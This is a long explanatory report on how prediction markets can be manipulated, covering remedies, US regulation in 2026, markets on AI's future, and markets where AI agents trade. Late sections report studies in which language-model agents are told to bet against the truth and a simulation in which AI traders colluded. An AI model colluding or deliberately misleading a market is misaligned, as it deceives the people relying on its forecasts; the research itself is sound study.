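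DL News reports that the French trader Théo at one point held more than 20% of the Yes shares on Trump, while the largest holder of Harris shares had 7%. An $850 cap would have prevented that. But if his private polling was as good as he believed, the cap would also have kept nearly all of that information out of the price.

### Making a push more expensive

An exchange that doesn't want to limit its customers' positions can instead make the price harder to move. Under Hanson's scoring rule, pushing the price from 0.50 to 0.55 costs $105 when b is $1,000 and $1,054 when b is $10,000. The same increase in b raises the operator's maximum loss from $693 to $6,931. Even at the higher b, the sponsor's expected loss on each push is only about $50, which is little money for a campaign.

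Undoing the push in the deeper market earns a correcting trader about $50 instead of $5, so more people will look for errors. But the correction also costs ten times as much, so a deeper market helps only when it attracts more money from correcting traders.

Exchanges with order books can pay traders to keep offers standing. In August 2026 the CFTC's staff told exchanges to describe the terms of such programmes in full when they file them, according to Willkie's *CFTC Advisory on Incentive Programs for Prediction Markets* (2026). The terms matter because a sponsor who is holding a price also keeps large offers standing, so a carelessly designed programme could pay the manipulator.

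Averaging the price over time works well against short pushes. The 44-point fall in Bush's price on TradeSports in October 2004 was over within about six minutes. Even if the price had been 44 points too low for all six minutes, a 24-hour average would have moved by less than a fifth of a point. A sponsor who wants to shift that average by ten points has to hold a ten-point distortion for a whole day, which gives other traders a day to respond.

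Averaging makes the published figure lag behind real news. If a candidate's true chances jump from 40% to 80% at noon, a 24-hour average will show only 50% at six in the evening. Averaging also doesn't protect against a sponsor who can keep subsidising trades for weeks. It suits a newspaper's weekly forecast better than election night, when Trader B needed to hold the price for only an hour and a half.

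### Showing readers more than the price

Betfair's prices exposed Trader B, so comparing exchanges is an obvious precaution. A newspaper could print the middle price of three exchanges, so that a sponsor would have to keep the price distorted on two of them. This works only for questions that several exchanges list on the same terms, which excludes many of the small contracts whose prices are easiest to move. A gap between exchanges is also an unreliable sign of manipulation. Clinton and Huang found such gaps throughout the 2024 campaign, and traders on one exchange may copy a false price from another, as may have happened with Matt Mahan.

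Any limit or disclosure rule for individual traders depends on knowing who they are. PredictIt hired an outside company, Aristotle, to check its customers' ages and identities. Polymarket's public records show only wallets, and one person can open many, as Théo did.

US regulators will soon have better information. On 23 November 2026, the CFTC announced a final rule on reporting trades in event contracts that traders have paid for in full (Crowdfund Insider, *CFTC Publishes Final Rule Concerning Data Reporting Requirements For Certain Event Contracts*). Exchanges must collect data on traders' identities from 29 January 2027 (Tupikova, 2026, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*). The proposed version set the default reporting level at 25 contracts, which can pay at most $25 in total (FindKnowDo, *CFTC Proposes Futures Reporting Regime for Event Contracts*).

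Such a low threshold would make it hard for traders to hide a large position by splitting it among their own accounts. It would not stop a sponsor from paying friends or employees to trade under their real names, although investigators might find those payments. It also would not apply to trading on exchanges outside the CFTC's reach.

An exchange could tell the public how concentrated positions are without naming anyone, for instance by publishing the share of Yes contracts that the ten largest holders own. In October 2024, this would have shown readers that one side of the market depended heavily on a few accounts. But informed traders dislike revealing their positions, because others copy them before they have finished buying. Some might do less research or trade elsewhere. Traders may also take a large holding as a sign of inside knowledge and follow a sponsor instead of betting against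 it.

The easiest remedy is to report a market's depth beside its price. Readers would interpret a price of 36% differently if they also knew that $400 would move it five points. Andy Hall, the political scientist who writes Free Systems, has urged news organisations to take account of how much trading a market has, though Good Authority questions whether they can resist a dramatic number long enough to do so.

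Total trading volume is a poor substitute for depth, but a sponsor can fake depth too. On election day in 2012, Intrade had bids for far more Romney contracts than were for sale. A reader who saw only the bids would have thought the price unusually hard to move. Publishing the cost of moving the price in each direction would have exposed the imbalance.

### US law in late 2026

The Commodity Exchange Act already forbids a registered exchange to list a contract that is readily susceptible to manipulation. This is Core Principle 3 of the 23 that exchanges must follow, and Mondaq's *CFTC Issues Request for Comment and Staff Advisory on Prediction Markets* describes it as a specific statutory duty. Exchanges must also be able to prevent manipulation and price distortion, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CFTC Issues Staff Advisory and Advanced Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026). Another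 principle requires position limits or similar controls where necessary and appropriate but doesn't specify a size. Some exchanges now allow positions worth millions of dollars. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* recommends considering limits on trade sizes or budgets for election markets, where exchanges can enforce them.

A strict reading of the ban on listing manipulable contracts would rule out many small markets whose prices a few hundred dollars can move. In March 2026 the CFTC's staff asked exchanges to consult them before opening certain markets that might be vulnerable to manipulation or insider trading (Bloomberg Government's *CFTC Offers First Guidance on Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026)). The staff were mainly concerned about events that one person or a small group controls, according to Dechert's *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts*. But a subsidised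 trader can distort a contract's price without controlling the event, even if the contract is on the weather.

The CFTC also asked the public whether prediction markets are easier to manipulate than other exchanges. According to K&L Gates' *2026 Mid-Year Prediction Market Report*, some observers think the agency's enthusiasm for these markets leads it to understate the risk of manipulation, which it had previously identified in contracts with all-or-nothing payouts.

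The main new rule, the CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), was proposed in June and sets out how the agency would decide whether certain contracts are contrary to the public interest. The agency would weigh how much useful information a contract's price provides against threats to the integrity of the market. But the test applies only to contracts involving unlawful activity, terrorism, assassination, war or gaming (which includes sport), and the list does not include elections.

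The CFTC approved the final rule on 4 December 2026 (Newsroom America, *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities*). The rule takes effect 60 days after publication (CoinLab, *CFTC finalizes public-interest test for prediction markets*). In October the agency had also proposed adding event contracts to the legal definition of a swap, a type of derivative it oversees (Tupikova 2026, *CFTC Carves Licensed Sportsbooks Out of the Swap Definition*). That would strengthen its claim that federal law, not state gambling law, governs these contracts.

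Recent enforcement has attracted attention mostly for insider trading. Santa Clara University's *Prediction markets news reporting and ethical stakes* mentions such prosecutions. In *Big Players ravage prediction markets*, Hanke and Koppl (2026) quote Europe's securities regulator, which wrote in September that prediction markets are "rife with insider trading". Dechert observes that lawyers and regulators have yet to work out which kinds of trading in these markets count as manipulative.

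Deliberately creating a false price is illegal in US derivatives markets, even if the manipulator makes no profit. In a traditional manipulation case, the government has to prove that the trader could influence the price, that the price was artificial, that the trader caused this and that the trader intended it. For Trader B, Betfair's prices and Intrade's records would have helped prove the first three. Intent would have been much harder to prove, since even researchers with a record of every trade could not rule out that the trader was hedging or stubbornly believed Romney would win.

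## Markets on the future of AI

A few hundred dollars can move some prediction markets on artificial intelligence. Readers use these markets to judge which company is ahead, how soon AI will match human abilities, and how governments will respond.

### What people can bet on

The most heavily traded AI contracts are bets on who will have the best model at the end of the month. Polymarket and Kalshi both settle them using the text leaderboard of Arena, a site that ranks models by having users compare their answers. According to DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026), trading on Polymarket's version peaked at $36.3 million for December 2025 and fell to $4.2 million for October 2026. Trading on Kalshi's version totalled $471,000 and $97,000 for the same two months.

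Other contracts depend on a particular test score. Kalshi lists one on which company will lead the coding table of LiveBench, a set of programming and reasoning tests, on the morning of 31 December 2026. In April, Struct, a site that tracks Polymarket, showed a 22% chance that OpenAI's next model would debut with a score of at least 1,500. An earlier Polymarket contract paid No if any of several events occurred, including an AI model scoring at least 85% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2 or *Time* naming AI its Person of the Year by the end of 2025. Struct's *Nothing ever happens AI edition* records $211,000 of trading by 1,278 people.

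Polymarket has a contract on whether the United States will enact an AI safety bill before 2027, which stood at 27% in April. Another, listed in Struct's *Artificial Intelligence Markets*, is on whether a moratorium on AI data centres will pass by the same date.

Some contracts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. A series on when OpenAI will achieve AGI, apparently Kalshi's, had drawn $507,000 by January 2026, according to a listing on Solflare, a cryptocurrency wallet. Traders then put the chance at 23% before 2028 and 40% before 2030.

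Manifold also has many AI questions. Metaculus covers similar topics but has no trading. Its users submit probabilities, which the site combines into a forecast, so a rich user cannot buy extra weight. To manipulate the forecast, a sponsor would have to recruit forecasters or open fake accounts.

### What a ten-point move costs

Polymarket trackers publish the total value of the standing orders in each contract, which limits how much it can cost to push the price. A trader has to clear only one side of the order book, so if the orders are split evenly, a ten-point move costs at most half the total, unless new orders arrive during the push.

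The table applies this rule to three contracts, using figures from Orrery's *Will OpenAI have a #1 AI model by December 31, 2026?*, Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?* and Orrery's *Will xAI have the best AI model at the end of December*.

| Polymarket contract | Date | Trading | Standing orders | Most a ten-point move should cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI has a top-ranked model by 31 December 2026 | May 2026 | $153 in a day | $3,000 | $1,500 |
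| OpenAI announces AGI before 2027 | June 2026 | $78,000 in total | $9,139 | $4,600 |
| xAI has the best model at the end of December 2026 | July 2026 | $1,000 in a day | $35,100 | $17,600 |

The real cost can be far lower. The price of the first contract fell by 30.5 points on a day when traders exchanged only $153. That contract was a few days old, though, and the fall may have been a correction to a poor opening price.

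A trader can also move some displayed prices before buying anything. In early November, Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* showed a 65.5% chance that the company would be worth between $1.5 trillion and $1.75 trillion when it listed on the stock market. That figure was the midpoint between the best offer to buy, at 62.7 cents, and the best offer to sell, at 68.3 cents. A new offer to buy at 68.2 cents would have raised the displayed chance to about 68%. For a valuation between $2 trillion and $2.25 trillion, the best offers were 3.2 and 11.1 cents, so a new offer to buy just below 11.1 cents would have raised the displayed chance from 7% to 11%.

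### Why distant questions are easier to distort

The return that traders require for locking up their money matters most when a question takes years to settle, as some about AI will.

Suppose that a contract settles in ten years, the right price is 0.30 and a sponsor holds it at 0.50. A No share costs 50 cents and is worth 70 cents on average, so buying it returns 40% over ten years, or 3.4% a year. If safe assets such as government bonds yield 5% a year and the exchange pays no interest on stakes, the same 50 cents in bonds would grow to 81 cents. A trader who buys No to correct the price should therefore expect to end up 11 cents a share worse off than one who buys bonds.

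In general, if the right price is q, safe assets yield r a year and settlement is T years away, buying No beats the safe asset only when the price is above

1 − (1 − q) / (1 + r)^T

With q at 0.30, r at 5% and T at ten years, this comes to 0.57. If Yes trades below that price, traders don't gain by buying No, even before allowing for risk.

The same reasoning applies to prices that are too low. A Yes share worth 30 cents in ten years is a better investment than bonds only if it costs less than about 18 cents today. Between 18 and 57 cents, a trader who knows the right probability has no reason to put new money on either side, so the price can stay where the last trade left it and the sponsor may not have to buy again.

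Traders who already own Yes shares are an exception, because they can sell a share worth 30 cents for 50 and be paid immediately, however distant the settlement. The sponsor has to buy whatever they sell. But a new or thinly traded contract has few such owners, and once they have sold, correcting the price further requires someone to lock up money until settlement.

A trader could also buy No, hoping to sell when the price falls back next year. That works if news arrives or enough other traders join in, but those traders face the same calculation. The sponsor's advantage also shrinks as settlement approaches. At a price of 0.50, buying No starts to beat the bonds when about seven years remain. Until then, for roughly three years in this example, traders who plan to hold their shares to the end have little reason to bet against the sponsor.

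### How interest on stakes changes the calculation

Suppose the exchange pays interest of 3.5% a year on the value of each position, and the trader puts each payment into the 5% bonds. The interest makes up for 70% of what the trader gives up by not holding bonds. The trader then loses only the other 30%, so buying No becomes worthwhile at any price above 0.41 instead of 0.57. If the exchange paid the full 5%, any price above 0.30 would be worth correcting.

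The next table shows the range of prices at which traders have no reason to put in new money, if the correct price is 0.30 and safe assets yield 5%.

| Time to settlement | No interest on stakes | 3.5% interest on stakes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.29 to 0.33 | 0.30 to 0.31 |
| 3 years | 0.26 to 0.40 | 0.29 to 0.33 |
| 5 years | 0.24 to 0.45 | 0.28 to 0.35 |
| 10 years | 0.18 to 0.57 | 0.25 to 0.41 |

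Kalshi pays 3.5% on cash and open positions to US customers whose monthly balance averages at least $250. Interactive Brokers, a stockbroker that also offers event contracts, pays 3.13% on the value of its Forecast Contracts. In March 2026 Polymarket was paying 4%, but only on 13 listed political events, and none of its AI markets qualified. Kalshi and Polymarket can change their rates at any time, so a trader cannot count on ten years of payments.

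Interest would have mattered for the January price of 40% on AGI before 2030, because settlement was four years away. Without interest, buying No at 60 cents would have beaten a 5% bond only for someone who put the chance of AGI by then below 27%. With 3.5% interest, it would have beaten the bond for anyone who put the chance below 36%. A trader who put it at 30% would therefore have bet against the price only with interest.

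The exchange also pays interest to the sponsor. At 3.5%, a sponsor with $400,000 in overpriced Yes shares would receive about $14,000 a year. The payments help correct the price only by attracting traders to the other side.

### When nobody knows the right price

In the examples above, other traders know that 0.30 is right. For many AI contracts, traders may not even agree on what would count as a Yes.

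Polymarket's AGI contract pays if OpenAI "or an official representative of the company" announces by the end of 2026 that it has created AGI. In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) adds that he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. The company was not officially calling the model AGI, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

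A company president is surely an official representative, but it is much less clear that a statement of personal belief counts as an announcement. Suppose two traders each see a 5% chance of an unmistakable announcement before the deadline. If there is none, the contract might still pay out because of Brockman's remark. A trader who gives that a 10% chance should value Yes at about 15 cents, while one who gives it a 50% chance should value it at about 53 cents, even if they agree completely about OpenAI's technology. A sponsor who held the price at 40 cents would be hard to expose, because nobody could show that the price was wrong.

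Traders who correct a manipulated price also take on a risk unrelated to AI, since a correct forecast can lose money if a disputed outcome is ruled the other way. Such disputes are common enough to worry them. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, put total trading on Polymarket events with disputed outcomes at about $972 million.

Election traders can compare a price with polls and statistical models, but few comparable estimates exist for AGI. Rasooly and Rozzi observe that prediction markets are now the only source of probabilities on many important questions. This makes the price more useful to readers but harder to check. In their experiment, prices recovered faster when Metaculus also had a forecast on the question.

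Comparing a market's price with expert forecasts may not show whether the price is wrong. In late August, Kalshi's price for Anthropic to lead the LiveBench coding table at the end of the year was close to 60 cents. A panel of eight experts gave Anthropic a median chance of 35% and OpenAI 36.7%, according to 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. If the panel was right, a No share costing about 40 cents was worth 65 cents, an expected return of more than 60% in four months. But Anthropic already led the table by two points, and eight opinions are weak evidence against a market. The gap could have come from uninformed buying or from traders who knew better than the panel.

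### Who might pay for a false price

AI companies compete for investors, customers and staff, all of whom might prefer whichever company seems to be winning. A company about to list on the stock market, or one of its shareholders, could gain from a price that implied a high valuation. Its rivals would have the opposite interest. Campaigners might want AGI to look close so that regulation seems urgent, while industry lobbyists might want it to look distant.

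People already use these prices as evidence. In March 2026, after the US government labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", the Astral Codex Ten post *Mantic Monday* used prediction markets to judge how much the company had suffered. On Polymarket, the chance that Anthropic would reach a valuation of at least $500 billion that year had fallen from 90% to 76% and then recovered to 83%. The post treated the recovery as a sign that the label had done little damage. By mid-March, about $370 would have been enough to push the same price from 90% to 75%, so someone who wanted the label to look either devastating or harmless could have afforded to move it.

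A motive to manipulate these markets is not evidence that anyone did, and because the markets are small, an innocent trader can move prices in the same way. Rasooly and Rozzi made the best-documented attempts to move these prices. Their first sample must have included about a hundred AI markets, and they bet in roughly two thirds of them. Those bets were part of an experiment, though, and the lasting effect they found is an average across all topics, not just AI.

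### Short contracts with clear rules

The monthly best-model contracts avoid most of these problems. On 24 November, Polymarket's price implied a 97.25% chance that Google would have the top model at the end of the month. Google's models held the first three places on Arena's text leaderboard, with scores of 1,539, 1,528 and 1,523. If a sponsor had pushed Google's price down to 80 cents, anyone could have checked the leaderboard and bought Yes for an expected return of about 22% in less than a week, too short a time for lost interest to matter.

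Many people also follow these contracts closely. Drew reported in *When Will We Reach AGI* that traders had bet nearly $10 million in one week on OpenAI's latest model. A sponsor in such a market faces people who read release notes for a living and programs that can check a leaderboard every few seconds.

Some of the best-informed traders work for the AI companies. Drew also described companies rushing to stop their employees from betting with confidential information. An employee who knows that a model is about to be released can correct a false price before the public has any reason to doubt it, so stopping such bets would remove some of the sponsor's most capable opponents. But insiders also make a sponsor's manipulation harder to detect, because other traders may mistake a large unexplained purchase for a sign of an upcoming launch.

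Comparing exchanges is less useful here than it was for the 2012 presidential election. Each of Kalshi's monthly contracts is for a single model, while Polymarket's are for companies. In October 2026 Google won on Polymarket, but every Kalshi contract settled at No because none of them was for the winning model. The exchanges also check the leaderboard two hours apart and break ties differently. A price gap between them therefore does not necessarily mean that either price is wrong, or that betting on both exchanges will guarantee a profit.

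A short deadline does not guarantee many traders either. In August, Kalshi's best-model contracts drew about $155,000, less than a twentieth of Polymarket's total. The leaderboard is easy to check, but it measures something narrower than the contract's title suggests. In November, new OpenAI models joined Arena's separate coding index, which has no effect on the monthly contract. A reader who sees Google at 97% for "best AI model" learns only that Google will probably lead one ranking of text answers, and could still pick the wrong model for writing software.

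## Markets in which AI agents trade

Some AI agents trade against people on public prediction markets. Others trade only with each other, in a market that a designer sets up to combine the predictions of several models. The designer decides how much money each agent gets, and so can subsidise one of them without meaning to.

### AI traders on public exchanges

Ordinary investors can now let AI agents trade for them. Robinhood, one of the largest US retail trading platforms, announced in May 2026 that customers could connect their own agents to their accounts (Galanis 2026, *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*). In September, the investing app Public began letting users' agents trade on real-world events through a partnership with Kalshi (Grigera Naón 2026, *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up*).

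It is hard to tell from public records how much of the trading these agents do. *Market Attention and Information Quality in On-Chain Prediction Markets* (2026) notes that Kalshi's trade reports contain no user identifier, so they can't be used even to count the people trading. The same paper reports 2.39 million active wallets on Polymarket, but *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) notes that a wallet is not always one person. A wallet that trades at all hours is probably run by a program, but that program may not use a language model.

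*Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six leading models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi between 12 January and 9 March 2026. Every 15 to 45 minutes, each model received current prices and a list of its holdings, and could search the web before deciding whether to trade. All six lost money, with losses ranging from 16.0% to 30.8% and averaging 22.6%.

The same models lost only 1.1% on average on Polymarket, but they traded there for half as long as on Kalshi and could pick any market instead of choosing from a fixed list. One of them won 71.4% of the Polymarket bets it held to settlement, but a high win rate does not guarantee a profit. A trader who pays 80 cents a share and wins 71.4% of the time loses about 11% of the money staked.

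Human traders often lose money too. More than half of Polymarket accounts lost money on the 2026 midterm elections, according to CBS News' *Most Polymarket users lost money betting on the U.S. midterms, report finds*. Developers have replaced all six models with stronger ones since March, so the six models' losses are weak evidence about the agents people use now.

Zhang and colleagues did not allow their agents any extra money. An ordinary owner can keep topping up a losing agent from their salary, which affects the price much as a sponsor's money would, even though the owner doesn't care what the price is. One such owner hardly matters, but if thousands use the same model, their agents may all make the same mistake at once.

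The experiment could not test whether AI traders correct false prices, because the agents' positions were too small to move the market.

### What AI agents infer from a price

Galanis tested this in 1,772 laboratory markets, each with three AI traders. Each trader received part of the information needed to answer a yes-or-no question, then traded with a program that used Hanson's scoring rule. Together the three had enough information to answer the question, but each had to work out what the others knew from their trades.

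In the two easier versions of the task, the median market gave the right answer a probability of almost 1. This fell to 0.73 in a harder version and 0.5 in the hardest, which is no better than a coin toss. Three newer models, tested in April 2026, did better on every version except the hardest, where they produced prices near 0.5 instead of prices that strongly favoured the wrong answer.

To test whether manipulation would mislead the agents, Galanis started the price at 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. The starting price had no detectable effect on average, but it mattered in the hardest version. Agents that could work out the answer apparently corrected a false price, while the others were more likely to be influenced by it. The experiment tested a single push to the price, not repeated buying.

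Studies of other automated traders have found mixed effects on markets. Galanis cites some in which they made prices more informative, but also work by Weller (2018) showing that they can discourage traders from doing the research that Hanson expects manipulation to encourage. In simulations by Dou and colleagues (2025), AI traders colluded and made the market less efficient.

### Budgets as weights

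The designer of a private market can use money purely to keep score. Barbu and Lay's *An Introduction to Artificial Prediction Markets for Classification* (2011) describes such a market built from classifiers, programs that assign probabilities to the possible answers to a question. Every classifier starts with the same budget. It bets part of its budget on each training example, and the market pays out once the correct answer is known.

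In the simplest version, each classifier stakes a fixed fraction η of its budget and divides the stake in proportion to its probabilities. The price of each answer is then a wealth-weighted average, as it is for log-utility traders. After the payout, a classifier with budget β has

β × (1 − η + ηh / c)

where h is the probability it gave to the correct answer and c is that answer's price. When η is 1, the budgets also change in the same way as log-utility traders' wealth. The final budgets serve as weights for new predictions.

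A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, is the same kind of market with every budget fixed at 1. Barbu and Lay found that adjusting the budgets often gave better predictions. Like the guarantee for log-utility traders, their price equations assume that no outside money comes in.

### One agent with a refilled wallet

Suppose that ten log-utility agents have 100 credits each and believe that an event has a probability of 0.20. An eleventh believes 0.90, and the operator sets its wallet to 400 credits before every round. The starting price is

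(1,000 × 0.20 + 400 × 0.90) / 1,400 = 0.40

Now suppose that the market runs for many rounds on similar questions, and 0.20 is right each time. What happens to the price depends on the rules about money:

| Rule | The ten agents' credits | The eleventh agent's credits | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 1,000 | 400 | 0.40 |
| The ten keep their winnings | 10,000 | 400 | 0.23 |
| Operator resets every wallet each round | 1,000 | 400 | 0.40 |
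| The ten keep their winnings, and the refill grows to match | 10,000 | 4,000 | 0.40 |

If the ten agents keep their winnings, they gain about 167 credits a round on average at first. Once they have 10,000 credits, which takes on the order of a hundred rounds, they gain only about 41 a round, because the price is nearly right and leaves less to win.

Resetting every wallet preserves the error, even though it treats all the agents alike, because the ten agents gain no influence however often they are right. A refill that grows with their winnings has the same effect but costs whoever pays for it much more.

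### Logical induction and the need for a limit

In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues used limited budgets in a proof about good reasoning. They wanted to assign probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved or refuted, such as the claim that a distant digit of π is a 7. They treated each probability as the price of a share that pays 1 dollar if the claim is true.

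The traders in this market are all the strategies that a computer can run reasonably fast (in polynomial time). A trader exploits the prices if its possible losses are limited but its possible profits are not. The aim is to find prices that no trader can exploit, because a trader could make money from any pattern the prices didn't reflect.

The method combines three programs. Budgeter limits each trader's losses to a budget b by shrinking trades that could exceed the limit and stopping a trader that has lost everything. TradingFirm multiplies the orders of trader number k with budget b by 2^(−k−b), so that later traders and larger budgets count for less, and adds up the results for every trader and every whole-number budget. MarketMaker uses the combined order to set prices that keep TradingFirm's total gain below 1 dollar, however long the market runs.

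No trader can exploit these prices. If one could, one of its budgeted versions would make unlimited profits inside TradingFirm. The other traders' losses could not cancel those profits, because their weighted budgets add up to at most 2 dollars. TradingFirm would therefore make unlimited profits too, which MarketMaker's prices rule out.

If someone refills one trader's budget without limit, that trader's losses can cancel another trader's unlimited profits. TradingFirm's total profit then stays below 1 dollar, as MarketMaker requires, even though the prices are wrong.

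Suppose a share in "1 + 1 = 2" still trades at 50 cents after someone has proved the statement. Only two traders are active, and they have equal weight. Every day one buys a share and the other sells one, whatever the price. Their orders cancel, so MarketMaker can leave the price unchanged while the buyer gains 50 cents a day at the seller's expense.

If the seller has a budget of 10 dollars, the money runs out after 20 days. Only the buyer's order is then left, and MarketMaker has to raise the price almost to 1 dollar to prevent further profits. If someone keeps refilling the seller's budget, the price of a proved theorem can stay at 50 cents forever. With more buyers, the seller would have to sell more shares to cancel their orders, and the refills would have to be larger.

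A large but limited refill does not invalidate the proof, because it only raises the 2-dollar limit on what the other traders can lose, and unlimited profits would still exceed the new limit. But the guarantee applies only in the long run and gives no useful deadline for correcting any particular price.

### Language models told to bet against the truth

Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, tested a market of language models in which some agents were told to bet against the truth. They used ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, and gave each copy 100 dollars. The agents traded on series of 50 questions, each with one right and one wrong answer, and carried their winnings and losses from one question to the next. The agents betting against the truth were given no more money after the initial 100 dollars.

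For comparison, groups of agents also debated the questions without betting. The table shows how often each group reached the right answer. An honest agent working alone was right 70.2% of the time.

| Honest agents | Hostile agents | Market | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 59.2% | 67.3% |
| 2 | 8 | 58.8% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 9 | 59.6% | 44.0% |

The market held up better than debate when most of the agents were hostile. This may be because agents lose money on wrong bets but not on misleading arguments, but testing that explanation would require a version of the experiment that refills agents' money. The experiment is also a poor guide to the damage one hostile agent can do. The paper reports 67.6% accuracy both for ten honest agents and for nine honest agents plus one hostile one.

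In another version, hostile agents skipped a trade if the market already strongly favoured the right answer, since betting against it would be expensive. They skipped about 45% of their trades. With one honest agent and nine hostile ones, accuracy rose from 58.4% to 75.2%. An agent with unlimited refills would not have this reason to skip trades.

The honest agents had a weakness of their own, which was that they tended to get the same questions wrong. The correlation between two copies' errors was about 0.70. If N agents' errors have correlation ρ, the agents are worth

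N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. Ten copies were therefore worth about 1.4, and no number of extra copies could raise this much above 1.4. Mixing models from different developers lowered the correlation to about 0.40, so that ten agents were worth about 2.2.

Begin and colleagues traced much of the similarity to preference optimisation, a stage of training that teaches a model to favour answers people prefer. In one family of models, it raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80. All the models were small by current standards, and the questions were about common misconceptions, which may have made shared errors more likely.

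### Rules for a market among agents

A designer who wants losing agents to lose influence has to control every way of adding money. A ban on deposits is not enough if each new agent gets 100 free credits, because an operator whose agent goes broke can register another. A safer rule gives each operator a fixed total of credits for all its agents, present and future.

Letting agents keep their winnings from round to round protects the price from a fixed refill. But one agent may end up with all the money even when a mixture would predict better, as happened in the simulation by Kets and colleagues. *Isoelastic Agents and Wealth Updates in Machine Learning Markets* (Storkey, Millin and Geras, 2012) describes an alternative in which agents spread their money equally over a batch of questions and bet on all of them at once. Their winnings then set the weights for a mixture. Unlike a full reset,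 this still penalises poor predictions.

Storkey and colleagues show that replacing one agent with two identical ones changes nothing if each gets half the money. If each gets a full allowance, an operator can gain influence by entering copies. Suppose the ten agents in the earlier example are copies of one model. If together they are worth 1.4 independent forecasters, as estimated, they should have about 140 credits between them instead of 1,000. But with the eleventh agent still at 400 credits, that change would raise the starting price from 0.40 to 0.72. A designer who gives copies less money therefore has even more reason to stop refills.

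*Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (2026) models copies of the same AI agent that make different predictions because they receive different material about the same question. Ten copies that have each read a different document may deserve more money than ten that have all read the same one.

A designer can also stop an agent's wealth from affecting its bets. In *Machine Learning Markets* (Storkey, 2011), agents with exponential utility (a particular attitude to risk) place the same bets however much money they have. In the example with ten agents at 0.20 and one at 0.90, the price would be about 0.26, and giving the eleventh agent more money would not change it. But losses would not reduce that agent's influence either, and its operator could raise the price to 0.60 by entering nine more copies. The agents would also need to be allowed unlimited debt.

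Finally, the designer has to decide whether agents see the price before they form a view. If the ten agents in the example gave the price a weight of four fifths and their own judgement one fifth, the eleventh could hold the price at 0.67 instead of 0.40. Hiding the price prevents this, but it also stops agents from learning what others know, which the agents in Galanis's experiment had to do to find the answer. The designer can compromise by recording each agent's probability before showing it the price and letting it trade. If the agents' later bets are much closer to the price than their recorded probabilities were, the designer can see that they are following the price.
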